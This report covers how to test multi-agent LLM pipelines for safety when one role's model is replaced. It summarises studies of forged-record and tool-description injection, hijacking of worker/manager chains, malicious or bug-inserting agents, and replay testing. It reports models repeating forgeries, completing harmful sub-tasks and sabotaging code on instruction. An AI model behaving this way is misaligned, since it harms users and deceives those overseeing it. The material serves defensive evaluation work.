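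Random variation may explain part of the mismatch, since the researchers ran each fact only once in most conditions. Where they measured the same fact twice, the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs. On 180 facts, that would be about 23 changed outcomes, which would typically move the total by about five. The rises from 0 to 20 and from 1 to 44 are much larger than that. The gap between 20 and 22 is smaller, so the close match in that row is weak evidence that the two rates are equal. Conditions near 0% or 100% probably vary less than average, and those in the middle more.

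Which model is weakest also depends on the attack. In a simulation with 18 models, the researchers measured how often a forged document changed a model's answer and how often another agent's unsupported claim did. Models that were more vulnerable to one tended to be less vulnerable to the other (rank correlation −0.76). The forged document changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol every time, but Llama 3.3 70B's only 5% of the time. The unsupported claim never changed the answers of Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6-sol, but it changed Llama's 13% of the time. A company that ranked these models by one test would choose the wrong reader for the other attack.

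### Where the warning gets lost

In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Haiku sent to the orchestrator, Opus 5. With the combined forgery, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the missing provenance, which Opus always noticed for itself. Opus accepted the false claim in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out this warning. It also accepted the claim in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included the warning, so Opus contributed to the errors too.

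This comparison shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not control what Haiku put in its summaries. In runs with the archivist's note, the warning made little difference. Opus accepted the claim in 4 of 55 runs with the warning and 16 of 125 without it (p = 0.32).

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the orchestrator's occasion to check. Against the combined forgery, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack failed in a code repository, where a model can check a claim with a single search. But delegation changes both what the orchestrator sees and how much it checks. Wang and Mannby have not run the experiment that would separate these effects, which is to keep the delegation and force or forbid one look at the original record.

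The researchers also replaced the last model in a chain of three. An attacking model tried to mislead a worker, the worker wrote a report, and an *aggregator* answered the question from that report without seeing the source. They tested five aggregators from three developers, and each gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of runs. When the worker had been misled, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs. When the aggregators also received the source, none of the five made a mistake in 780 runs.

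Swapping one aggregator for another in this chain would show almost no difference between models that differ greatly elsewhere. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 97.2% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96.0%. Yet in the 18-model simulation, another agent's unsupported claim changed GPT-5.5's answer 1% of the time and Gemini's 43% of the time. The aggregator's judgement could not affect the result in this chain because the report it received contained nothing to judge.

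The weak point can also lie in how a scaffold divides the work. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave the same harmful request to two agent frameworks. In Magentic, the orchestrator recognised the harm, but the sub-agent carried out its small piece of the task because it could not see the purpose. In LangGraph, the orchestrator missed the harm and passed on the whole request. One sub-agent refused, so the orchestrator gave the task to another, which complied. A more cautious sub-agent might have helped in LangGraph, but in Magentic it would have had little reason to refuse.

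The same weakness may also do more damage in one role than in another. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of systems with a planner and an executor, tested attacks that plant instructions in the prompt of one of the two. For tasks about private data with Gemini models, the attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time through the planner and 63.2% through the executor. In another group of tasks, both rates were 85.2%. These tests changed a model's instructions instead of replacing the model, so they are only indirect evidence about swaps.

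### Adding a deliberately malicious model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, asked what happens when one member of a group of models is malicious. They started with five versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different kind of task, and added a sixth that they had made harmful in one of four ways. They instructed it in its prompt to behave badly, altered its internal activations while it ran, trained it on wrong or unsafe answers, or trained it with a reversed reward so that bad answers scored well. They then measured the group's scores on ten datasets under four kinds of collaboration, with two methods of each kind:

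- **Routing.** A router picks one model to answer each question. The malicious model did the most damage here, lowering the average score by up to 21.7% with one method and 35.0% with the other.
- **Discussion.** The models debate or give each other feedback for three rounds. The largest average falls were 4.8% and 7.1%.
- **Joint prediction.** The system combines the models' scores for each possible next token. Simple averaging showed no overall fall.
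- **Merging.** The system combines the models' weights into a single model. One method was unaffected on average because it discards models that lower the score. The other fell by up to 8.1%.

These percentages are relative to the original score. The headline figures are average falls of 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety.

The safety average combines two datasets whose scores moved in opposite directions. On CocoNot, which tests whether a system declines requests it should not fulfil, scores fell by 22% on average. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, the published scores imply an average rise of about 6%. Across all 240 combinations of method, malicious model and dataset, the score fell in about half and rose in about 40%. Some rises were large. With one routing method, adding the model trained on reversed rewards raised the SafetyBench score from 51.5% to 77.7%.

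This study is difficult to compare with an ordinary replacement, mainly because Yang and colleagues add a model instead of replacing one. They compare a group of five with a group of six, so the result combines the effect of a malicious member with the effect of a larger group. Group size might explain some of the rises, and adding a sixth model that had not been made malicious would have shown how much it matters by itself.

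The new member was also designed to cause harm, while a company choosing a cheaper reader expects an ordinary model with ordinary faults. The study is closer to a stress test, like a company swapping in a model it knows is harmful to check whether its tests detect it. Its results depend on how well the researchers made each model malicious. The model they only instructed to behave badly outscored the normal Qwen model on five of the ten datasets when it worked alone. That may be why its effect on the groups was small, at 3% to 4% for routing and discussion.

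The results also suggest that a system isn't always as weak as its weakest agent. The model with altered activations scored 0% by itself on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding it to the pool lowered one routing method's score from 73.8% to 26.0%, but the debating group's score went from 65.3% to 65.9%. The bad model's answer goes straight to the user if the router picks it, whereas in a debate the other models can outvote it. The purchasing assistant's reader is more like a model that the router always picks, because no other model reads the email.

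Yang and colleagues also tested defences. In the better ones, an outside supervisor, either a judging model or a model trained to score answers, rates each member's first answer and disables the lowest scorers. On average, the defences brought scores back to 95.3% of their original level, though only to about 89% on CocoNot. But the original level comes from a group without a supervisor, and removing weak members evidently helps in general. On a set of coding problems, the group that used feedback scored 64.3% with neither a malicious model nor a supervisor, and 87.9% with both. The recovery figure therefore overstates how well the defences deal with malice.

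### What a one-role swap identifies

Replacing reader A with reader B while planner P and executor E stay in place measures

Δ(A → B, given P and E) = h(B, P, E) − h(A, P, E),

with the scaffold, tools and tasks also fixed. The planner and the executor are part of the definition. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, give a general version of this for any change to one agent, such as removing it, rewriting its prompt or replacing its model. They treat an agent's importance as an answer to a particular question, which depends on the change, on what the other agents are doing and on the score that the tester cares about.

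One experiment used a medical advice system with several roles, all running on GPT-5-mini, and replaced one role's model at a time with Qwen 3.5 27B. Replacing the safety reviewer lowered the system's medical ethics score by 0.08 and its diagnostic accuracy by 0.01. Replacing the specialist raised the ethics score by 0.06 but slightly lowered accuracy, so a tester who looked at only one of these measures would choose a different model for the specialist depending on which one it was.

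The gains from replacing single models were not additive either. Replacing three roles together raised the ethics score by 4 points, less than replacing the specialist alone. The researchers seem to have tested the single and combined replacements on different questions, so the difference may be due to chance. In another of their systems, a business assistant, two agents had the same job, and adding the second brought no gain. When one agent can do another's job, replacing either one may show no effect, although replacing both could do harm.

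An invented example shows how much the other roles can change the result for the purchasing company. Suppose reader A presents the fraudster's account as genuine in 5% of inboxes and reader B does so in 20%. When the account is presented as genuine, planner P pays it 60% of the time, and planner Q, which checks more carefully, pays it 10% of the time. Neither planner pays an account that the summary marks as unconfirmed.

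| | Reader A | Reader B | Rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner P | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Planner Q | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points |

With a margin of two points, the company should reject reader B if it uses planner P and could accept it if it uses planner Q. Both results are correct because the effect of reader B depends on the planner.

The effect of a swap sometimes carries over from one orchestrator to another. In Wang and Mannby's reference harness, using GPT-4o mini as the sub-agent instead of a copy of the orchestrator raised harmful revisions from 4 to 98 under Opus 4.6 and from 1 to 97 under Sonnet 4.6. A tester can learn this only by running the swap under both orchestrators, which is a first step toward a crossed design.

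The effect of replacing the model in one role includes the changes this causes in the other roles, so it doesn't show which role is at fault. Replacing an equal sub-agent with Haiku 4.5 raised harm in Claude Code, but changes elsewhere in the pipeline could undo much of it. In one test on 40 facts, the pipeline made 15 harmful revisions without a defence. Adding a verifier told only that the store might be unreliable cut this to 1, and telling the orchestrator to read the record itself cut it to 0. The company could therefore attribute the harm to the sub-agent's careless reading or to the orchestrator's failure to check, and fix either one.

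Approval of a reader therefore lasts only as long as the rest of the pipeline stays the same. If the company approves reader B with planner Q and later moves to a cheaper planner, it needs to compare readers A and B again, even though the reader hasn't changed.

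## Experiments that vary the models in two roles

By replacing one model at a time, the purchasing company learns how reader B behaves with the company's present planner. To learn what happens when the planner changes too, it has to run the combinations. A *crossed* experiment tests every candidate model for one role with every candidate for another, and the smallest has four configurations. The harm rates below are invented, and all four configurations use the same executor, scaffold and inboxes.

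| | Planner P (old) | Planner Q (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A (old) | 4% | 6% |
| Reader B (new) | 10% | 24% |

The new reader alone adds six points and the new planner alone adds two. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would give 4 + 6 + 2 = 12%. The pipeline with both new models actually reaches 24%, so the interaction is 12 points:

I = h(B, Q) − h(B, P) − h(A, Q) + h(A, P) = 24 − 10 − 6 + 4 = 12.

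The effect of each swap depends on the other by the same amount. Replacing reader A with reader B adds 6 points with planner P and 18 with planner Q, a difference of 12. Replacing planner P with planner Q adds 2 points with reader A and 14 with reader B, also a difference of 12. These figures therefore can't show which model is responsible for the interaction. Perhaps reader B often leaves the sender's name out of its summaries. Planner P usually asks for a missing name and planner Q pays without it, but this difference rarely matters with reader A, which always gives the name. A company that tested planner Q only with reader A would see a rise of two points, just within its margin.

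### Adding effects or multiplying them

Suppose the pipeline with both new models had a harm rate of 15% instead of 24%. The interaction would then be three points, since the separate swaps still predict 12%. But reader B multiplies harm by 2.5 (from 4% to 10%) and planner Q multiplies it by 1.5 (from 4% to 6%), and 4% × 2.5 × 1.5 is exactly 15%. On a ratio scale there is no interaction:

[h(B, Q) × h(A, P)] / [h(B, P) × h(A, Q)] = (15 × 4) / (10 × 6) = 1.

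The two scales can disagree about whether swapping both models causes more or less harm than the separate swaps predict. A harm rate of 13% would be one point above the 12% predicted by adding and two points below the 15% predicted by multiplying. On the log-odds scale, which Hardy and colleagues used for agent leaderboards, the prediction is about 14.5%.

Multiplying the two models' effects makes sense when a fraudster has to get past the reader and then the planner. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, reader B quadrupled harm with either planner, an increase of nine points with one and 1.5 with the other. Adding the effects makes sense when each model can cause harm separately, for instance when the reader copies account numbers wrongly and the planner invents them.

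The tester has to choose the scale before seeing the results, because the same four numbers can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other. Points suit the company's decision, since its margin is in points and it loses money per payment. Ratios may be better for working out how the fraud gets through. A harm rate of 15% puts the system outside the company's margin whichever scale the tester chooses.

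### Twelve managers and seven workers

*The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest crossed experiment on agent safety. A *worker* model examines a request and reports on it, and a *manager* model reads the report and decides whether to act. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a plausible story that uses the field's own terminology, without the usual injection tricks, such as text that poses as a system command. Liu and colleagues call this *semantic hijacking*. They ran 42,000 attacks over 12 managers and 7 worker configurations. As the workers became more capable, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9%, with a peak of 94.4%.

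An average over managers measures the effect of the worker, but it can't show an interaction, where that effect depends on the manager. Suppose there were only two managers and the average rose from 18% to 64%. Both managers might have gone from 18% to 64%, with no interaction. Or one might have gone from 18% to 34% and the other from 18% to 94%, an interaction of 60 points. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the rate for each pairing of manager and worker.

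The peak suggests that managers did differ, but a manager that is careless with every worker could also produce it. *Why Upgrading Your AI Auditor to a Smarter Model* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the study, reports a more informative comparison, in which attack success under one manager was 20.6% with Llama 3.1 8B as the worker and 94.4% with DeepSeek-R1. That rise of 74 points is 28 more than the rise in the averages, so an interaction seems likely if the figures are right. However, the podcast is a weak source, and it describes this same rise as "nineteen times worse" when the ratio is about 4.6. The headline result is best read as a large worker effect, probably with an interaction between manager and worker as well.

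Smaller crossed experiments have similar gaps. *PEAR* pairs planners and executors only within one developer's models, and it runs its attacks on three pairs each from the GPT and Gemini families, though measuring one interaction takes at least four. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) crossed two sizes of orchestrator with three sizes of sub-agent, but measured success on general assistant tasks rather than safety. When the 8B orchestrator could reason at length before acting, it scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with sub-agents of 1.7B, 8B and 32B parameters. Without that reasoning, the size of the sub-agent mattered more, so testing sub-agents under only one of these settings would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

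### Was it the confident reports?

Liu and colleagues attribute the worker effect to *linguistic certainty*. In their account, stronger workers more often mistake the attacker's story for a legitimate request and confidently endorse it, which managers treat as a reason to act.

They tested this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. The analyst estimates how much certainty rises with capability, and how much attack success rises with certainty among workers of equal capability. Multiplying these estimates gives the part of capability's effect on attack success that runs through certainty. For example, suppose one step up in capability raises certainty by two units and attack success by 13.5 points, and each unit of certainty adds five points to attack success. Certainty then accounts for 10 of the 13.5 points, or 74%.

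Liu and colleagues found that share in tests of 14 workers without managers, and the 95% intervals excluded zero under two methods. For the full system with managers, where the analysis had only six workers, they claim only that the result pointed the same way. So the evidence is strongest without a manager, although the explanation depends on how managers react.

The analysis is also correlational. A worker that believes the story will probably both sound certain and recommend the action, so the belief could cause the harm regardless of tone. A direct test would keep each report's facts and verdict, vary how certain it sounds, and count how often the manager acts.

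Liu and colleagues' results from testing remedies are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it. Safety instructions to the worker did not reliably help. Pairing two workers with different areas of competence cut attack success from 52.8% to 2.0% and barely affected legitimate requests. A model that is a poor worker alone may therefore be useful in a pair, and swapping the model in only one role would not reveal this.

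### What else differs between strong and weak models

A tester can't change a model's capability while keeping everything else about it the same. Stronger models also tend to be newer and larger, come from different developers and have different safety training. With only seven workers, any of these differences could produce a trend, and running more attacks on the same seven would not show which one did. According to the podcast, Liu and colleagues ranked workers by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found a rank correlation with attack success of about 0.81. That is just above the threshold of about 0.79 for significance at the 5% level with seven models.

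*ATLAS* presents a method for attacking multi-agent systems. Its attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 38.6% against the weaker GPT-4o mini, which looks like the same paradox of the more capable model being less safe. But Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of the attacks. Whether capability appears to raise or lower risk therefore depends on whether a tester compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 or with Opus.

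### Larger models as saboteurs and as repairers

Comparing different sizes of one developer's model removes some of these differences. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) compares five sizes of Qwen 3.5 and five of Gemma 3. Its pipeline imitates a software team in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer each act once, in that order. The engineer writes the code for one of 164 short Python problems. In the malicious version, the engineer is instructed to insert subtle bugs that look like honest mistakes.

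In the basic pipeline, a tester role reports on the code, but no role acts on the report. In the corrected pipeline, a *fixer* rewrites the code if the tester finds a fault. The table gives the share of problems that the final code solved when the prompts were short.

| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 61.6% | 59.1% | 61.6% |
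| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Without a fixer, the largest Qwen model did the most damage because it was best at following the instruction to sabotage. The smallest models did no damage, since their code was equally bad whether or not they were told to sabotage it. With a fixer, the damage nearly vanished for Qwen and shrank to a few points for Gemma.

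McAllister and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment that varied the engineer's instructions and whether a fixer was present. For Qwen 27B, the malicious instruction lowered the score by 53.7 points without a fixer and by 0.6 with one, an interaction of 53 points. One model filled every role in each run, so no run combined different models. Testing every saboteur size with every fixer size would take 25 pairings per model family, and they ran the five in which the sizes match. They conclude that a model's ability to repair sabotage keeps pace with its ability to commit it. They did not test a 27B saboteur with a 4B fixer, which is the relevant pairing for a company with an expensive engineer and a cheap reviewer.

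Their claim that the fixer restores normal performance is also a little too strong. With short prompts, the attack still broke 27 solutions across the ten models and accidentally repaired only five. None of the ten comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but each had only 164 problems. With the longer prompts from MetaGPT, the software their pipeline is based on, the attack broke 50 solutions and repaired 67, so the remaining harm may depend on the prompts.

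Of the 19 surviving attacks on models of 9B or larger with short prompts, the tester missed the bug in 7 and the fixer failed to repair it in 11. In the last one, the tester found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase that signals "no issues", so the software skipped the fixer. Replacing either model would not have prevented that failure.

The malicious instructions also described the engineer as someone who tests the reviewers' debugging skills. Larger models may have complied partly because the sabotage looked like a legitimate exercise, so the study is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when an attacker has tricked it.

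### When a weaker model is the danger

These results seem to contradict Wang and Mannby, who found that weaker sub-agents raised harm by repeating forged records that stronger ones rejected. But the studies used different tasks, and a more capable model is better both at noticing forgeries, which protects the system, and at carrying out instructions or writing convincing reports, which can harm it.

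| Study | Attack | Which model raised harm | What capability probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mannby | Forged record, usually with visible flaws | Weaker sub-agent | Noticing the flaws |
| Liu and colleagues | Plausible story around a harmful request | Stronger worker | Writing a confident endorsement |
| McAllister and colleagues, no fixer | Direct instruction to insert bugs | Larger model in every role | Carrying out the instruction |
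| McAllister and colleagues, with fixer | The same instruction | No clear trend | Both sabotage and repair |

Results from other attacks fit this pattern. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools, and the five most capable models carried them out in over 89% of cases. The attack failed on some weaker models because they could not follow the steps. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) likewise found that models producing better plans, articles and code were more likely to take harmful actions.

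The clearest support comes from Wang and Mannby's simulation with 18 models. The models most easily swayed by a forged document tended to be the least swayed by another agent's unsupported claim. Strong models such as Claude Opus 5 showed this pattern most clearly, perhaps because they give documents more weight, which is good judgement if the documents are genuine.

This explanation came after the results, and the studies also differ in their models, roles and measures of harm. To test it, the purchasing company could compare weaker and stronger readers on two types of fraud in one pipeline. Half the frauds would contain a flaw that a careful reader can find, such as a notice dated before the invoice it corrects. The other half would be well-written stories without such a flaw, such as one about a supplier's bank closing a branch. If the explanation is right, the stronger reader should reduce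 harm on the flawed frauds but not on the stories, where it might even increase harm.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose a pipeline has k roles and the company is considering m models for each, counting the one now in use. Replacing one model at a time requires 1 + k(m − 1) configurations, which are the current one and m − 1 replacements in each role. Testing every combination requires mᵏ. A tester can also change at most two roles at a time, which adds (m − 1)² configurations to the one-at-a-time total for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of roles.

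| Roles | Models per role | One role at a time | Every change to one or two roles | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 33 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 106 | 1,024 |

With 800 inboxes per configuration, four roles and three models take 7,200 runs one role at a time and 64,800 runs for every combination.

A *full factorial* design tests every combination of models and roles, which is practical for small pipelines. *EO-Agents* (2026) ran all eight assignments of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the filter, generator and judge roles in a pipeline that proposes research hypotheses from Earth-observation data. It measured quality, not safety. The paper objects to the usual practice of fixing one model per role and treating the resulting scores as if they depended only on the hypotheses.

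### Running only part of the grid

A *fractional factorial* design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. This takes fewer runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*.

Suppose the company wants to replace all three models in the purchasing assistant, moving from reader A, planner P and executor E to B, Q and F. The full design has eight configurations. A half-size design uses four of them, chosen so that each new model appears twice and each pair of new models appears once. In this invented case, the new reader makes no difference, but planner Q and executor F together add 12 points.

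| Reader | Planner | Executor | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | E | 4% |
| B | Q | E | 4% |
| B | P | F | 4% |
| A | Q | F | 16% |

The new reader, B, appears to lower the average harm rate by six points, from 10% with reader A to 4%, only because the one configuration that combined Q and F used reader A. The reader's effect is aliased with the interaction between planner and executor, and more runs of the same four configurations would not separate them. The company would also never have tested the configuration it plans to deploy, which uses all three new models.

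Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations can separate the effect of each factor from every interaction between two factors. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)*, a study of fish diets, did this for eight nutrients at two levels each, with 16 diets instead of 256. But the 16 diets give only seven estimates for the 28 pairs of nutrients, so each estimate mixes four interactions.

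A designer can test fewer combinations if the aim is only to find promising candidates. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional pieces of a prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, three at a time, using 21 of the 455 possible combinations. Fifteen pieces form 105 pairs, so 21 results are too few to estimate every pair's interaction. For a safety test, the company could run a fraction of the combinations to find the roles that matter most, then test every combination of models in those roles. It should always test the exact configuration it intends to use.

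### The price of measuring an interaction

Suppose each configuration gets n independent runs, and the outcome of one run has variance v. A measured harm rate then has variance v/n. Variances of independent measurements add up whether the tester adds or subtracts the measurements, so:

- a single swap, which compares two rates, has variance v/n + v/n = 2v/n;
- an interaction, which combines four rates, has variance 4v/n.

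With the same number of runs per configuration, the estimate of the interaction therefore has twice the variance of the estimate of a single swap's effect. Estimating the interaction as precisely takes twice as many runs in each of twice as many configurations, or four times as many runs in total. If the interaction is also half as large as the swap's effect, detecting it with the same power takes eight times as many runs per configuration.

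In practice v differs between configurations, because v = h(1 − h). Extending the earlier sample-size formula to four rates gives

n = 7.85 × [sum of h(1 − h) over the four configurations] / I².

For the invented rates of 4%, 10%, 6% and 24%, this comes to about 200 runs per configuration, or 800 in all. If the last rate is 15%, the interaction is only three percentage points, and the test needs about 2,700 runs per configuration, or nearly 11,000 in all. Using the same inboxes for all four configurations reduces these numbers when several configurations tend to fail on the same inboxes.

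The same runs can be used to estimate the effect of each role more precisely. The estimated effect of replacing the reader, averaged over both planners, has variance v/n, half that of a single swap, because it uses data from all four configurations. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends factorial trials of therapy components partly for this reason. But the average can be misleading when the interaction is large. In the first example, the new reader adds 6 points with one planner and 18 with the other, for an average of 12.

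Estimating many interactions from few results can make predictions worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a question-answering task with an 8B model. A statistical model with only the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores, and adding every pairwise interaction raised that to 94%. But when the researchers predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the simpler model explained 87% and the one with interactions only 75%, because the extra terms had mostly fitted noise.

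### What crossing two roles still misses

Crossing the reader with the planner can't reveal harm that also requires a particular third model. For example, planner Q might forward reader B's mistakes, but the bank details might reach the fraudster only if executor F also skips its usual confirmation. A test that used executor E in every run would miss this harm. Measuring an interaction among three roles takes eight rates, and by the same reasoning the variance of the estimate is 8v/n.

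*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a cooperation game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each agent gains by keeping its tokens, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Qwen Plus gave nothing when it played with copies of itself, and Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of its turns. But a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time. In mixed groups that included both Qwen and Grok and had no manager to punish them, the two models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20.

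Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can keep one defector in check but not two. Their results don't fit this neatly, because every mixed group with Qwen lost at least nine points of cooperation when it had no manager, including the group without Grok. The outcome seems to depend on which agents surround the defector as well as on the number of defectors. Testing the models in pairs would miss this, and testing for only a few rounds would miss the late collapse.

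Most safety tests reset the system after every task, so they can miss effects that build up over time. In *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), an unauthorized agent tries to take part in tasks outside its remit. Attack success rose during the attacks and kept rising after they stopped at task 63, because the system had kept the attacker's content in its memory. A crossed test that wiped the memory between tasks would not distinguish a pair of models that stores such content from a pair that forgets it.

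The number of agents can matter too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that tests of single agents can't show how a swarm would evolve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical reason from a study of agents in financial markets. It describes a "risk floor" equal to the average correlation between the agents' behaviour multiplied by the variance of each agent's errors. In an invented example, better models cut that variance from 1.0 to 0.6 but raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5, so the floor rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The risk floor rises even though each agent has improved, because the agents make the same mistakes at the same time more often. The study finds that more capable models behave more alike, but doesn't establish why.

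### One replacement is not a sample of models

A tester who replaces reader A with reader B learns about B, but not how sensitive the reader's role is to the choice of model, because that depends on all the models that might fill it. For example, the three weaker sub-agents that Wang and Mannby tried under one orchestrator differed widely in the harm they caused.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true harm rate from one candidate model to the next. If the tester tries r models with n runs each, the variance of their average harm rate is approximately

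τ²/r + v/(r × n).

Suppose τ is 8 points and the average harm rate is 10%. With 800 runs of one model, the estimate of the typical model's harm rate has a standard error of about 8.1 points. Almost all of that error comes from the choice of model, so more runs of the same model can never bring the standard error below 8 points. Running four models 200 times each reduces it to about 4.1 points.

This assumes that the tester picks models more or less at random, but real candidates are usually the popular ones, several of them from the same developer. Even with a random choice, a few clean results prove little. If five replacement readers all turned out to be safe, as many as 45% of the models on the market could still be unsafe, since five random picks would then all be safe about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The company doesn't need to know the share of unsafe models to decide whether to buy reader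 B, but it does before it lets each department choose its own reader.

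## Reusing recorded runs to test a replacement

The experiments described so far run the whole pipeline from scratch for every configuration, which is expensive and mixes the effect of a new model's first output with the effect of everything that follows. *Record and replay* can help with both problems. During an ordinary run, software saves every model and tool response. Later it reruns the pipeline, answering some calls from the saved responses and sending the rest to real models and tools.

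Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. Chawla and Koul adapted the method to agents in Chronicle, a tool they described in September 2026. A developer marks each *boundary*, meaning a point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model's version and sampling settings. It can then replay the run in two ways:

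- **Full replay** answers every call from the record, so the run comes out the same without any model call. It tests only the ordinary code between the calls.
- **Cut-point replay** runs some of the crossings live, with new code, and answers the others from the record. The developer chooses which.

### Six recorded incidents

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents, each of which calls a model, then a tool, then a model again. Each agent's tool does something unsafe because it lacks a check. One agent deletes a production file, for example, and another sells about $190,000 of shares when the customer asked for about $1,000. The agent most like the purchasing assistant sends a payment to an account that an attacker has substituted.

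The cut-point test takes the first model response from the record, including its bad instruction, and runs the tool live. In all six incidents, the original code failed the test, while the code with the missing check added and a harmlessly reworded version both passed. A simpler test that used recorded responses for every call failed all three versions, because it returned the recorded unsafe result whatever the new code did.

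The researchers also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details such as a status label, so none of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording covers one input, and an altered check could still fail on a different payment.

In 20 repetitions, full replay reproduced every run exactly. This shows that the saving and retrieving work, but the "models" in these agents were simulated and always gave the same response. The agents had no loops, retries or teams of models. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests themselves, and they changed a tool's code rather than replacing a model. In a swap test, the live part would be a real model whose answers vary, so the company would still need repeated runs.

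Recording also creates a risk because the saved copies may contain personal data and secrets. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it stores anything. The purchasing company would have to replace each account number with a consistent stand-in, or its ledger check would have nothing to compare.

### Finding where reader B does its damage

Replacing reader A with reader B raised the purchasing assistant's unsafe payments from 6 to 22 in 200 inboxes. Replay can show how much of that rise came from B's first report on each inbox and how much came later. Suppose the planner sometimes sends the reader a question, such as who sent an email. The company saves the first reports from both live tests and replays each set to the unchanged planner, with reader A answering the planner's questions live both times. The replay figures are invented.

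| Run | First report | Who answers questions | Unsafe payments in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live A | Written by A during the run | A | 6 |
| Replay with A's reports | Saved from live A | A | 7 |
| Replay with B's reports | Saved from live B | A | 16 |
| Live B | Written by B during the run | B | 22 |

Comparing the two rows for reader A tests the replay setup. The results should differ only by chance, because the planner receives the same reports from the same reader in both. A large gap would suggest that the planner normally receives something the recording missed, or that the replay delivers the reports differently. The replay has to present each report as the reader's result, since Wang and Mannby found that models were more likely to treat identical text as true when it came from a sub-agent than from a peer.

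The two replays differ by nine payments, which measures how the wording and content of B's first reports affect this planner. The replay with B's reports and the live run with B differ by another six payments, which measures the effect of B also answering the planner's questions. Six is a small difference, and the company would need to test more inboxes to be sure of it. If it persists, a better summary template would remove only part of the harm, because B also gives worse answers when the planner asks for details.

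The saved reports make it easier to study whether the reader or the planner is at fault, which these contrasts don't show. The company can give B's 200 reports to planner Q without calling a reader again, as long as Q asks no questions. If it also adds the sender's name wherever B left it out and changes nothing else, any fall in unsafe payments measures the effect of that omission. The same method could directly test Liu and colleagues' claim that managers act on confident wording.

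Replaying one report several times shows only how much the planner varies on the same input. The company has to save several reports per inbox to capture the reader's variation as well.

### The step at which replay must become live

A saved response answers the request that the old model made. Suppose the inbox is itself a tool, and reader A's recorded run went like this:

1. A asked for a list of the emails and received four subject lines.
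2. A opened email 2, a genuine invoice.
3. A opened email 4, the fraudster's notice of new bank details.
4. A wrote its report.

Reader B also requests the list, so the saved response can be reused. B then opens email 4, but the next saved response is the text of email 2, so the test has to switch from replay to live responses. Software that returned the saved responses in order would give B the invoice when it requested the bank notice, and vice versa. Any mistake in B's report might then come from the test rather than from B.

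Chronicle has a partial safeguard. When it answers a boundary from the record, it stops the replay with an error if the new run crosses that boundary a different number of times than the recorded run did. But both readers opened two emails, so the counts would match. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the check misses changes of order that leave the counts the same.

Matching saved answers to requests by their content works better. When B asks for email 4, the software could find its text in the record and return it. This is safe for data that never changes, but B might open email 3, which A never opened. The same request can also need a different answer later in the run, for example if B checks the bank balance after making a payment that A didn't make. From the first step where B acts differently from A, the tester therefore needs a working sandbox, restored to its state just before that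 step.

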